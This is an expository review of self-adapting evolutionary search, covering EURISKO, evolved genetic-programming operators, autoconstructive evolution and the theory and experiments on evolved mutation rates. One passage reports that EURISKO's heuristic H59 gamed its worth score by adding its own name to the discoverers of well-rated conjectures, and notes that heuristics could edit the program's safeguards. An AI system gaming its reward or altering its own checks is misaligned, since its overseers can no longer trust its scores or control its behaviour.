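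But Lenat helped EURISKO win. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. A forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggests that the game may simply have been vulnerable to anyone who simulated enough battles. Lenat doubted that systematic or random search would succeed in so large a space, but he reported no trial of a plain evolutionary algorithm on the same simulator. The tournaments therefore can't show how much the evolved heuristics contributed.

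Another of Lenat's experiments bears more directly on evolved mutation. In a simulation of competing animals, EURISKO recorded which traits tended to change together in successful offspring and made those changes together in later mutations. One animal gained thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports that evolution made almost no progress with random mutation and rapid progress with these heuristics, but he gives no figures.

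### A heuristic that took credit, and why progress slowed

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat could not see why it was so good, but eventually found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eiben and colleagues later warned of the same kind of cheating when penalty weights evolve. Heuristics could have edited any safeguard written in ordinary EURISKO code, so Lenat finally put a small part of the code where no heuristic could change it.

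EURISKO's main control loop chose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic. Lenat represented the loop as concepts from the start so that the program could modify and improve it, but every attempt to do so produced bugs.

Changing heuristics was hard for a related reason. EURISKO's predecessor, AM, discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Lenat came to believe this worked because LISP and mathematics are so closely related that a small change to a short definition often gives another meaningful one. But the conditions and actions of his early heuristics could each run to more than a page of LISP, and random changes almost always broke them.

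Lenat's remedy was to divide each heuristic into many small labelled parts, so that a change to one part usually still made sense. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, EURISKO began to produce useful heuristics. It also had to invent new kinds of parts, about one for every seven heuristics it found. In 500 hours on mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

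For each new field, someone also had to type in a large stock of concepts and starting heuristics. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, writing on the Alignment Forum, identify this as a major limit on EURISKO and the reason Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to build a large database of common-sense knowledge.

### Evolving the operators of genetic programming

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, often represented as trees. A variation operator takes one or two programs and returns a new one. It is itself a program, so genetic programming can in principle evolve it too. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving the programs that modify programs in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Its subtitle refers to a "meta-meta-meta...-hook", because programs at a third level could modify the modifiers, and so on. The thesis is the earliest work on evolved operators cited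 in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016). Schmidhuber later designed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial.

Edmonds (2001) tested a two-level version in *Meta-Genetic Programming*. One population held candidate solutions and another held operators, both as trees. An operator receives two parents, each marked at a random point, and its instructions move the marks, cut out parts or insert part of one parent into the other. For example, if the parents are (a AND b) OR c, marked at "a AND b", and (NOT d) AND a, marked at "NOT d", the operator that inserts the first parent's marked part at the second parent's mark returns (a AND b) AND a. This is half of the ordinary crossover in genetic programming. Larger operator trees can combine several such steps.

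The first trials failed because the operators destroyed the variety in the solution population. To find out why, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 logical expressions. Average fitness rose slightly, from 4.01 to 4.06, but the spread of fitness and the size of the expressions both fell. Operators equivalent to half a crossover lowered fitness by about 2 per cent on average but preserved variety well. An operator's average effect is therefore a poor guide to its value, because an operator that usually lowers fitness can still help the search if it occasionally produces a much better solution.

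Edmonds removed the instructions that reduced variety and tried again on a problem that is hard for genetic programming: finding an expression of AND, OR and NOT that is true when an odd number of its four inputs are true. There were 600 expressions and 200 operators. An operator's score was the average ratio of a new expression's fitness to that of its parents, smoothed over three generations. Simple copying scores exactly 1, while most operators that change anything score less, so Edmonds had to penalise copying heavily to stop it from taking over the operator population.

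In the best of 14 runs, the search with evolved operators found a perfect solution in 36 generations, compared with 93 in the best run of ordinary genetic programming. It took 28,800 evaluations, counting those of operators as well as expressions, compared with 55,800. The best run of each kind is weak evidence of typical performance, and the version with evolved operators also used stronger selection, which may account for part of the gain. That version tended to improve quickly and then stop, whereas the ordinary version slowed down gradually. The evolved operators also relied on making expressions longer. When Edmonds limited the depth of the expressions to 10, progress ended at about generation 30.

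In the experiment, a fixed set of ten operators varied the evolving operators, consisting of nine copies of the half-crossover and one rule that copied its input. Edmonds noted that a chain of operators acting on operators must end either in a fixed set like this or in a population that acts on itself. He left the second possibility for later research and doubted that the same operators would be best for varying both programs and operators.

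### Programs that build their own offspring

Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, took the second route with autoconstructive evolution. Each program contains a solution to the problem and the instructions for making its children, so both can change when the program reproduces. The system has no separate population of operators.

Spector designed the programming language Push partly for this purpose. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, such as numbers, text and program code. An instruction to multiply takes two integers from the integer stack and puts back their product. If the stack holds fewer than two, the instruction does nothing. Random changes to a Push program therefore never cause type errors, which avoids much of the fragility that Lenat encountered with LISP. And because code is a type of data, a program can build another program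 the same way it calculates a number.

In Pushpop, the first such system, each program made a potential child for every test case during scoring. Programs could choose their own mates and use a mate's code to solve the problem. Pushpop could solve only fairly simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples, and its solutions were often hard to understand.

AutoDoG, which Spector and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives programs less freedom. One reproduction goes as follows:

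1. The system selects two parents. For each, it starts with the whole population, goes through the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on each case in turn. This method, lexicase selection, favours programs that excel at particular cases over ones that are mediocre at all of them.
2. It places the genomes of both parents, which are linear lists of instructions, on a stack.
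3. It runs one parent as a program. Instructions that would read the problem's input now do nothing, while those for random numbers, which return fixed values during scoring, become truly random. Others can copy, delete, duplicate or randomise parts of the genomes.
4. The genome that the program builds becomes the child, if it passes a test described below.

Suppose a parent program has 100 genes, including instructions that delete one gene at a random position and replace another with a random gene when it reproduces. Its child has 99 genes. If the deleted gene is part of the solution, the child may solve the problem differently but still reproduces as its parent did. If the deletion instruction removes itself from the child, it changes the rule of variation, and the child's own offspring will no longer shrink.

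### Why the programs must not copy themselves

Most changes to a fairly good program make it worse, while an exact copy is as good as its parent. A program that only copies itself would therefore soon fill the population with identical descendants, and evolution would end. Spector and colleagues could have mutated the copies from outside, but then selection would no longer favour programs that generate useful variation themselves. Something similar happens in Avida, an artificial-life system whose digital organisms can vary their own offspring. In practice they almost always copy themselves exactly, and the variation comes from mutations that the system imposes.

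Earlier autoconstructive systems rejected only clones. A trivial change is enough to get around that rule, so AutoDoG uses a stricter test. The system mates a new child with itself several times and examines the temporary offspring. They must all differ from the child and from each other, and they must not all differ from the child by the same amount. If the child fails, the system replaces it with a random program, or with an empty genome if that program also fails.

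The test ensures that programs vary their children, but not that those children differ in how they vary their own offspring. Spector and colleagues acknowledged this gap and were looking for a better test.

### What autoconstruction solved

The main test of AutoDoG was to evolve a program that prints a given text with every space replaced by a line break and returns the number of non-whitespace characters. It succeeded in about 5 to 10 per cent of runs. No earlier autoconstructive system had solved a problem this hard, and the researchers had never seen random generation produce a solution. But ordinary genetic programming in Push, with human-designed operators, had already succeeded in about 50 per cent of runs, and Spector (2017) gives a figure of up to 95 per cent.

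Ordinary genetic programming in Push can also use lexicase selection and linear genomes, so AutoDoG's advance over its predecessors may come as much from those features as from evolved reproduction. Spector and colleagues said they did not know which parts were responsible.

One comparison covered a single successful ordinary run and a single successful AutoDoG run. In the ordinary run, the number of edits separating a child from its parent stayed below about 200 after the early generations. In the AutoDoG run, half of the children differed by fewer than 20 edits, but some differed by nearly 2,500. One group's genomes shrank from about 100 genes to almost none over some 50 generations, and the group then died out. The lineage that found the solution began at generation 91 and later split into two branches, one with genomes of constant length and one whose genomes slowly grew. This is good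 evidence that methods of reproduction changed during the run, but much weaker evidence that they improved, because it comes from a single run and the successful lineage descended from a random program that the system had inserted when a child failed the diversity test.

Many parts of AutoDoG could not evolve. The researchers fixed the test cases, the method of selecting parents, the available instructions, the maximum genome length and the diversity test. Each run also began with random programs, so any good method of reproduction had to evolve again from scratch.

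In 2017, Spector claimed that autoconstruction could succeed as often and as fast as ordinary genetic programming, and his slides mark at least one benchmark problem as solved only with autoconstruction. If the claim holds up, it removes the main objection to the 2016 results. *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution* (Spector and Moscovici, 2017) is only three pages long, which leaves little room for the detail that such a claim needs. In *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques*, Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo (2017) returned to operators represented as trees and evolved them together with solutions to standard real-valued test functions. They reported that this helped maintain diversity and led to better solutions.

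## Why selection often favours the wrong mutation rate, 1997 to 2022

Selection tends to favour exact copying, so AutoDoG needed a special test to prevent it. Similarly, when a simple mutation rate evolves with the solution, selection tends to favour low rates because they protect the next generation. High rates may lead to a discovery hundreds of generations later, but selection often removes them before then.

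### A trap that takes five flips to leave

Suppose a 100-bit string is on a local peak. Every change lowers its score except flipping five particular bits together, which raises it. At mutation rate p, a copy is unchanged with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ and escapes the peak with probability p⁵(1 − p)⁹⁵.

| Mutation rate | Unchanged copies | Escapes per billion copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 0.0000009 |
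| 0.01 | 37% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.45 |

The best rate for escaping is 0.05, or five flips per copy on average. A copy made at this rate is about 62 times as likely to escape as one made at 0.01, and about 1/62 as likely to be unchanged.

If a population makes 1,000 copies per generation, half at a mutation rate of 0.01 and half at 0.05, and discards the parents, about 98 per cent of the unchanged copies carry the lower rate after one generation. The higher rate has probably disappeared after two generations, though it would have needed about 420,000 to find the better string. Selection also favours rates below 0.01. A rate of 0.001 leaves 2.5 times as many unchanged copies as 0.01 but finds the better string 42,000 times less often.

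Selection acts on mutation rates even though the score does not depend on them. *Self-Adaptation in Evolving Systems* (Stephens, García Olmedo and colleagues, 1997) gives a minimal example with three kinds of string. A and C both have a fitness of 2, and B has a fitness of 1. A mutates into one of the other kinds with probability 0.1, while B and C do so with probability 0.01. If all three start equally common, A makes up 36 per cent of the population after one generation and C 42 per cent. By the same equations, C eventually settles at about 93 per cent and A at about 5 per cent.

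### A proof that a search can stay trapped for ever

In real-valued search, the step size σ can shrink so fast that the search never leaves a local optimum. Rudolph (1999), in *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, proved this for a strategy with one parent and one child, in which the child replaces the parent only if it is better. Each success multiplies σ by a constant above 1, and each failure multiplies it by a constant below 1. Rudolph called this self-adaptation, but it is a simplified one-fifth rule, which is a form of adaptive control.

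A numerical example shows why the search gets stuck. Suppose it has one variable, the parent is at a local optimum at 0, and the only better points lie between 5 and 7. With σ = 2, a mutation lands there with probability 0.6 per cent. If σ stayed at 2, the search would eventually escape, after about 170 attempts on average. But if each failure multiplies σ by 0.85, the chance of escape falls to 0.16 per cent on the second attempt, 0.03 on the third and 0.002 on the fourth. Later attempts add almost nothing, so the total chance of escape is only 0.8 per cent, however long the search runs.

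After k failures, σ is σ₀γᵏ, where γ is the constant below 1. For normally distributed mutations, the chance pₖ of reaching a target at distance D shrinks roughly as exp(−D²/2σ²). The sum of all the pₖ is finite, so the probability that every attempt fails, the product of all (1 − pₖ), is greater than zero.

The real one-fifth rule changes σ only after a batch of children. In the example, waiting for 100 children before each reduction lowers the chance of never escaping to about 45 per cent. Rudolph showed that no fixed batch size brings that chance to zero. Mutations from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large steps much more often than a normal distribution, do not remove the problem either. Their chance of reaching a distant target falls only in proportion to σ, but σ shrinks by a constant factor at each reduction, so the sum of these chances is still finite.

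Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, extended the proof to any number of variables, provided that each coordinate gets an independent random draw. Both proofs also assume elitist selection, so they do not cover Schwefel's log-normal rule with comma selection. However, Rudolph saw no obvious reason why non-elitist strategies should behave differently.

A minimum step size restores the guarantee that an elitist search will eventually escape, but it limits the accuracy of the final answer. On the 100-dimensional sphere, a minimum σ of 0.01 nearly stops progress at a distance of about 0.1 from the optimum. Rudolph found that the guarantee also holds if σ keeps shrinking, provided it shrinks very slowly. His schedule for normal mutations reduces σ by only about a third between the thousandth failure and the millionth. He preferred to keep the usual rule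 and add one child per generation from a fixed Cauchy distribution. This combines fast local progress with guaranteed escape, but he did not know whether it would help in practice.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because a search with a fixed rate of 0.05 is certain to leave the five-flip trap but needs 420 million copies on average to do so. Rudolph notes that strategies with shrinking steps approach a nearby optimum exponentially fast, so it may be better to run them several times. In the example with batches of 100 children, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is only about 4 in 10,000.

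The best solution to a constrained problem often lies on the boundary of the allowed region. Few mutations near this boundary are both allowed and better, so a success-based rule shrinks σ too early, as it does on a sharp ridge. *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces* (2008) proves that this happens to a one-parent, one-child strategy under a simplified model of mutation.

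### Evolved rates in digital organisms

Glickman and Sycara (2000), in *Reasons for premature convergence of self-adapting mutation rates*, describe a case where evolving rates soon became too low to be useful and the search stalled. They stress how strongly selection can favour solutions whose mutated copies are also good. A lineage can produce such copies by lowering its mutation rate or by moving to a part of the landscape where mutations do less harm.

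*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) measured how far evolved mutation rates fall below the best ones. The experiments used Avida, an artificial-life system whose organisms are self-copying programs. Each run started with 3,600 identical organisms of 100 instructions each and lasted about 15,000 generations. Organisms could evolve the ability to perform 77 logic functions, each of which doubled an organism's running speed and so helped it reproduce faster.

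The researchers first tried 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, with 50 runs of each. The best rate, about 4.6, raised fitness to about 10^14.5 times that of the original organism, or 48 doublings. They then let each organism carry its own rate. In half of all replications, this rate changed randomly, usually by less than 7 per cent.

In populations that started at 10 mutations per genome, the rate evolved downward, passed the best value and kept falling, and final fitness was equivalent to only 15 doublings. In populations that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a while but stayed more than 100 times below the best value, and fitness reached only about 4 doublings.

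Clune and colleagues showed why by competing organisms with the best long-term mutation rate against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could never improve. At the best long-term rate, 4.6 mutations per genome, fewer than 1 per cent of copies have no mutations. In separate runs with fixed rates, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness before generation 50, and the best long-term rate took the lead only after about generation 230, long after selection would have eliminated it.

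The result did not depend on how the rate itself mutated. The researchers varied the size and frequency of the rate's mutations by orders of magnitude and made increases more likely than decreases. In another version, they added a second level of evolution by letting each rate also control its own mutation. They report that evolved rates remained too low in every case, though they do not show the data.

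### Smooth landscapes and valleys

Clune and colleagues suspected that fitness valleys were responsible, so they built a simpler landscape where they could control the valleys. Genomes had ten positions, each A or B, and fitness depended only on the number of Bs. The favoured number changed every 300 generations, so there was always something to adapt to. To create a valley, they gave genomes with intermediate numbers of Bs the lowest possible fitness.

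With no fitness valley or a narrow one, evolved rates came close to the best fixed rate and gave slightly higher average fitness, because they could change during the run. With wider valleys, evolved rates were orders of magnitude too low. The best fixed rate rose as the valley widened, because crossing it took more simultaneous mutations, but the evolved rate fell.

The low rates did not win quickly here. With a valley three steps wide, the best rate was 0.24 mutations per genome. It eliminated a rival rate of 0.06 in 149 of 250 contests, each lasting 300 generations. It lost 24, and the rest were undecided. But every change of season gave lower rates another chance to take over. Once they did, discoveries became rarer, which gave still lower rates more time to spread. When the researchers removed the wait for a discovery by starting one organism with the higher rate on the far side of the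 valley, the lower rate won none of the 250 contests.

Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate will often beat self-adaptation on complex problems. This is convincing for Avida, but they found the best fixed rate only after 750 runs. Someone facing a new problem would also have to search for the best rate, whereas self-adaptation needs only one run. Self-adaptation also worked well on their smooth landscapes, and it provably helps on some problems.

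### When evolved rates rise again

Stephens and colleagues had seen evolved rates recover. Each of their strings used six bits to encode a solution, a number from 0 to 63, and extra bits to encode the mutation and crossover rates. The population of 500 first evolved towards the best numbers, 10 and 11. Once 60 per cent of the strings had reached them, the researchers changed the landscape so that the best solution was a single isolated string, three bit flips from the nearest old optimum.

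The average mutation rate fell while the population was converging and rose after the change. It fell again when many strings reached an intermediate peak, rose as the population left that peak for the new optimum, and then declined. Strings with high rates were more likely to reach the new optimum first, and their descendants inherited those rates as they multiplied. A comparison algorithm with a fixed rate of 0.01 never found the new optimum. Jumping there directly requires three bits to flip in the same copy, which at that rate happens about once in a million copies, or once in 2,000 generations. At a rate of 0.1 it would take about three generations.

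This is weaker evidence for self-adaptation than it first appears. The population contained more strings than there were possible solutions, and the mutation rate could not fall below 0.005. The researchers also did not compare the evolving rate with the best fixed one. On a harder problem, finding a short route through 33 cities, the best route found with evolving rates had a length of 11,662, compared with 11,040 for fixed rates, although the average route across the population was better with evolving rates.

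Other work also suggests that a changing environment can favour larger mutations. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations by Earl and Deem in which proteins evolved both small mutations and larger rearrangements. The larger changes became dominant when the landscape shifted faster or further. But rates still evolved too low when Clune and colleagues tried changing environments. A change seems to help only if lineages with high mutation rates can find an improvement before they die out. They can when it is three flips away among 64 possible strings, but not when it lies across a wide valley.

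### Scoring a rate by its best result

Like the operators that Edmonds evolved, a high mutation rate can be useful even if most of its results are bad. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu, 2022) therefore proposes scoring each rate by its best result. The method, Group Elite Selection of Mutation Rates (GESMR), works on real-valued solutions, so its "mutation rate" is a step size σ.

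GESMR keeps solutions and step sizes in separate populations. With 101 solutions and ten step sizes, a generation might go as follows. The best solution survives unchanged. The algorithm chooses 100 parents from among the better solutions, divides them into ten groups of ten and mutates each group with a different step size. It scores each step size by the largest improvement of any child over its parent in that group. The best step size survives unchanged, and the algorithm replaces the others with copies of the better ones, each multiplied by a random factor between 1/2 and 2.

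Suppose a large step size makes nine children much worse and one much better. Under ordinary self-adaptation, the successful child inherits the large step size, but most of its own children are worse again, and the step size tends to disappear with them. GESMR tries the step size ten more times in the next generation, whether or not any one solution survives.

Kumar and colleagues also argue mathematically that a step size of zero is never the best choice when step sizes are judged by the best of ten mutations. On a slope, a very small mutation is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the average change is about zero for any small step size σ. The best of ten changes, however, improves in proportion to σ. The argument requires a slope where the solutions are, so it does not apply exactly at a local optimum.

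The researchers tested the method on six standard functions with 2 to 1,000 variables. The comparison included fixed step sizes, self-adaptation, a one-fifth rule that doubled or halved σ each generation, and a method that chose between five or ten preset values based on their past results. It also included the best of ten fixed step sizes, each tried in a full run, and a version of GESMR that scored step sizes by their average result. The table shows final values, where lower is better, from five of the harder tests.

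| Function and number of variables | Best of ten fixed | One-fifth rule | Self-adaptation | GESMR | GESMR with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 30 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 15.6 |
| Rastrigin, 30 | 210 | 321 | 1,109 | 150 | 1,517 |
| Ackley, 100 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 16.3 | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| Rosenbrock, 100 | 3,172 | 518 | 946 | 943 | 15 million |
| Rastrigin, 1,000 | 26,000 | 41,000 | 89,000 | 60,000 | 96,000 |

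GESMR did much better than self-adaptation on the Ackley and Rastrigin functions, which have many local optima. The two methods were almost equal on the smoother Rosenbrock function. Scoring by the average result worked poorly, which is good evidence that scoring by the best result matters. But the one-fifth rule, which is much older and simpler, beat GESMR on three of these five tests.

To check whether the step sizes were good in the long term, the researchers ran a method that, every 100 generations, tried ten step sizes over the next 100 and used the best. On the 30-variable Ackley function, GESMR's step sizes were closer to that method's choices than self-adaptation's were, with mean squared differences of 1.4 and 12.6 on a logarithmic scale.

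Kumar and colleagues also evolved neural networks. GESMR beat self-adaptation at recognising handwritten digits and clothing, but lost to the one-fifth rule. It beat most other methods on three simple control tasks. On four 100-variable functions, GESMR's results were about ten times better than CMA-ES's for the same running time. It completed about 1,000 generations while CMA-ES completed 50, because CMA-ES must update its covariance matrix. This speed advantage would mostly disappear on problems where scoring the candidates takes nearly all the running time.

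GESMR failed on a fourth control task, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The researchers suggest this is probably because rewards are so rare that comparing groups does not show which step size is better. The five-flip trap would cause a similar problem. At a mutation rate of 0.01, a group of ten copies has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one unchanged copy, compared with 6 per cent at 0.05. Until some group escapes the trap, an unchanged copy is the best possible result, so scoring groups by their best result still favours the lower rate.

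## What has been proved about self-adjusting search, 1997 to today

Runtime analysis is the branch of theory that calculates how many evaluations a search needs, on average, to find the best solution. It works only for fairly simple functions, but on those it can compare a self-adjusting search with the best possible search that does not adjust itself. Experiments such as those in Avida can only estimate that comparison.

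### What a changing rate saves on LeadingOnes

The LeadingOnes function counts the ones before the first zero. In *Optimal Fixed and Adaptive Mutation Rates for the LeadingOnes Problem*, Böttcher, Doerr and Neumann (2010) calculated how long the algorithm with one parent and one child takes to optimize it.

At mutation rate p, a string with i leading ones improves with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ, so the average wait is 1/(p(1 − p)ⁱ) evaluations. The search does not have to wait at every value of i. Bits beyond the first zero have not yet affected any score, so each of them is still a one with probability 1/2. When the first zero flips, the search often gains several leading ones at once, and it stops at any given value of i only half the time. For a string of n bits, the expected total is therefore

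T = ½ Σ 1/(p(1 − p)ⁱ), summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

For a fixed rate of c/n and a long string, the total is close to n²(eᶜ − 1)/(2c²). The standard rate of 1/n gives 0.86n², and the best fixed rate, about 1.59/n, gives 0.77n². If the rate is always at its ideal value of 1/(i + 1), each wait is about e·i and the total falls to en²/4, or 0.68n². The table shows where the savings come from when n is 100.

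| Leading ones so far | Wait at rate 0.01 | Wait at rate 0.0159 | Wait at rate 1/(i + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 63 | 1 |
| 10 | 111 | 74 | 29 |
| 50 | 165 | 140 | 137 |
| 90 | 247 | 266 | 246 |
| Expected total | 8,600 | 7,700 | 6,800 |

The changing rate helps most at the start, where the waits are short anyway. Overall, it cuts the total wait by 21 per cent compared with the standard rate. This percentage stays about the same however long the string is, so the gain is only a constant factor. No other way of changing the mutation rate can save more here.

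Always flipping exactly one random bit is simpler and saves more evaluations. Doerr and Doerr note that such a search needs only 0.5n² evaluations, with nothing to adjust. A search with a mutation rate of 1/n wastes more than a third of its evaluations on exact copies of the parent.

### Finding the right rate without the formula

In *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates with Provably Optimal Success Rules*, Doerr, Doerr and Lengler (2019) proved that a simple success rule can perform as well as the ideal mutation rate without using the formula for that rate. The rule multiplies the mutation rate by Fˢ when a child is at least as good as its parent and divides it by F when the child is worse. These changes cancel out when one child in s + 1 succeeds, so s = 4 gives the one-fifth rule.

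On LeadingOnes, a child succeeds if it keeps all i leading ones, which has a probability of about e^(−pi). The rate p therefore settles near ln(s + 1)/i and falls as i grows, although the rule never uses i. The expected time is at most about

(s + 1)/(4 ln(s + 1)) · n².

The time is lowest at s = e − 1, where it is 0.68n² and 37 per cent of children succeed. With the one-fifth rule, the formula gives 0.78n², slightly longer than the time with the best fixed rate.

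The rule has five settings of its own: F, s, the starting rate, and the lowest and highest rates allowed. The proof requires F to be very close to 1, because larger adjustments keep moving the rate away from its best value. The best s depends on details of the algorithm, and is about 1.3 instead of 1.7 in a version that always flips at least one bit. That version needs about 0.404n² evaluations on strings of 10,000 bits, roughly a fifth fewer than flipping one bit at a time. In experiments reported in *Simple On-the-Fly Parameter Selection Mechanisms* (Doerr and Wagner, 2018), a similar rule gained about 18 per cent over the best comparable method with fixed settings.

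### A trap that inherited rates can leave

Much larger gains are possible on functions that need different mutation rates at different stages. Duc-Cuong Dang and Per Kristian Lehre constructed one in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*. It is LeadingOnes, except that the string of all zeros scores m instead of 0. The whole population starts on this string, which is a local peak because any other string with fewer than m leading ones scores lower. An elitist search can leave only by setting the first m bits to one in a single step. With 1,000 bits, m = 10 and a mutation rate of 1/n, that takes more than 10³⁰ copies on average.

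Dang and Lehre therefore used a non-elitist algorithm. To make each child, it draws two strings at random and copies the better one with mutations. The children then replace the whole population. To solve the problem, the search has to do two things, one of which favors a higher mutation rate and the other a lower one.

First, it has to leave the peak. A string that has just fallen off loses to any string still on it. If a share x of the population is on the peak, even the best fallen string has about 2(1 − x) children on average, so fallen strings can multiply only if x is below one-half. If mutation leaves a fraction q of copies unchanged, x settles at 2 − 1/q. This is below one-half only if q is below two-thirds, which requires a mutation rate above ln(3/2)/n, or about 0.41/n.

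Later, the search must keep a long run of ones. The best string in the population has two children on average, and at least one of them must keep all the parent's ones. Near the end of the search, this means q must be above one-half and the mutation rate must be below ln 2/n, or about 0.69/n.

Dang and Lehre proved that the algorithm takes exponential time with a fixed rate below the first limit or above the second. They describe this as a failure of any single rate, but their theorems do not cover rates between the two limits. By the calculation above, a rate of 0.55/n should work. It leaves about 27 per cent of the population on the peak, so the best fallen strings have nearly 1.5 children each on average, and near the end the best string has an average of 1.15 intact copies.

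They did show that self-adaptation can succeed with two rates that each fail alone. Suppose the rates are just under 0.41/n and 1.13/n, and each child inherits its parent's rate but switches to the other with probability 1/20. Most of the few children that switch to the high rate fall off the peak. This lowers the share of strings on the peak from one-half to at most about 46 per cent, which is just low enough for strings that have fallen off to multiply. Those strings then collect leading ones at either rate until about 60 per cent of the string is correct. Beyond that, strings with the high rate lose ones faster than selection can replace them, while strings with the low rate have an average of about 1.27 intact children that also keep the low rate. The low rate takes over, and the search finishes in polynomial time, of order n² if the population is small.

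Choosing between the two rates at random for every copy fails because a successful string cannot pass on the rate that suits it. Slightly under half of all copies are intact, so even the best string has, on average, less than one intact copy.

Dang and Lehre also tracked mutation rates in 1,000 runs on ordinary LeadingOnes with 200 bits, using rates of 0.4/n and 2/n. The population was split about evenly between the two rates at first, but soon moved to the higher one. It switched to the lower rate at around 60 leading ones and used it almost exclusively from 108 onward.

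### Doubling and halving the rate

Doerr, Witt and Yang (2018), in *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates*, call the trap function "slightly artificial", partly because the whole population has to start on the peak. They looked for a gain on OneMax, which counts the ones in a bit string.

On OneMax, changing the mutation rate during the search helps if each generation has many children. A search that keeps only the best of 1,000 children can use large mutations while many bits are wrong. Golnaz Badkobeh, Per Kristian Lehre and Dirk Sudholt found that a suitable rate for λ children, when d of the n bits are wrong, is ln λ/(n ln(en/d)) or 1/n, whichever is larger. With 1,000 children, this rate is about 4/n when half the bits are wrong and falls to 1/n when about one bit in 368 is wrong.

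The method in *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* finds such rates by trial. It doubles the current rate for half the children and halves it for the rest. With probability 1/2 it then adopts the rate that produced the best child. Otherwise it picks one of the two rates at random, which keeps it from getting stuck at a poor rate for long. Its expected running time on OneMax is within a constant factor of the best possible for any method that makes λ children at a time by mutation and treats all bits alike.

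The gain over a fixed rate of 1/n is of order ln ln λ, where λ is the number of children. ln ln λ has no upper limit but grows extremely slowly, from 1.9 for 1,000 children to 2.6 for a million. A fixed rate of ln(λ)/(2n), about 3.5/n for 1,000 children, achieves the same order of improvement if λ is large enough. The practical benefit of the adjusting rule is therefore that nobody has to know this better rate in advance.

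In that method, a rule outside the candidates sets the rate. Doerr, Witt and Yang proved that self-adaptation, in which each child inherits a raised or lowered version of its parent's rate, achieves the same order of time. They used comma selection, because a good string with a bad rate can block an elitist search. Suppose a parent in an elitist search has 95 ones out of 100 and a mutation rate of 1/2. Even if all its children first halve that rate, only about two in a billion are good enough to replace it. The proof requires the number of children to be at least a certain multiple of ln n, and the algorithm must prefer the lower rate when children have equal scores.

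### Replacing one parameter with three

Case and Lehre studied a version of LeadingOnes in which only the first k of n bits count and the search is not told k. With a mutation rate of 1/n, the search takes time of order nk. With a higher rate, it is faster when k is small but takes exponential time when k is close to n.

Their algorithm multiplies each inherited rate by either A or b. In one set of experiments, A was 1.2, b was 0.7 and the probability of an increase was 25 per cent, so three-quarters of children had a lower rate than their parent. The ranking pushes rates up because, among strings with equal scores, the algorithm ranks those with higher rates first, the opposite of the choice in the OneMax proof. This counteracts selection's usual bias towards low rates.

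Mutation rates cannot rise without limit, because strings with very high rates lose their leading ones. If the algorithm selects one string in eight, lineages with j leading ones die out when their rate exceeds about 2.1/j. This limit falls as j grows, and by staying below it the population remains close enough to the ideal rate.

Case and Lehre proved that, unless k is extremely small, the time is of order k², the same order as for a search designed with k known. If 100 of 10,000 bits matter (k = 100, n = 10,000), k² is 100 times smaller than nk, but the actual saving also depends on constants that the proof does not give.

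The method replaces one parameter, the mutation rate, with three (A, b and the probability of an increase). Case and Lehre raise this as an objection and reply that the mutation rate needs tuning for each problem, whereas one setting of the three works on many. The theorem supports their reply for this family of functions, since it holds for any A above 1 and a range of values for the other two, and none of these limits depends on k.

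The evidence for other problems is mixed. On three functions, with strings of 2,000 bits and k between 100 and 2,000, the self-adaptive algorithm's running time stayed roughly proportional to that of a search given k in advance, but so did that of a simpler adaptive rule with a single parent. On the version of OneMax where only k bits count, the self-adaptive algorithm roughly matched a fixed mutation rate of 1/n for small k and did worse for larger k. In separate runs on ordinary OneMax, its mutation rate stayed well above 1/n for much of the search. It did better on a gap that can only be crossed by flipping three bits at once, where its rate rose towards the ideal value instead of collapsing as rates did in Avida.

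### Results from 2026

Kötzing and Sander (2026), in *Anytime Analysis on BinVal*, showed that adjusting the mutation rate can greatly speed up searches that may stop early. BinVal reads a string of n bits as a binary number, so each bit counts for more than all later bits combined, and getting the first k bits right already gives a nearly optimal score. At a fixed mutation rate of 1/n, this takes time of order n log k, even if k is tiny. Kötzing and Sander proved that a rule that changes the rate according to whether the search accepts each child takes time at most of order k^(1+ε), regardless of the string's length. The designer can make ε as small as desired by choosing a constant. The result holds for all k much smaller than n at once, so nobody has to decide beforehand how good the answer should be.

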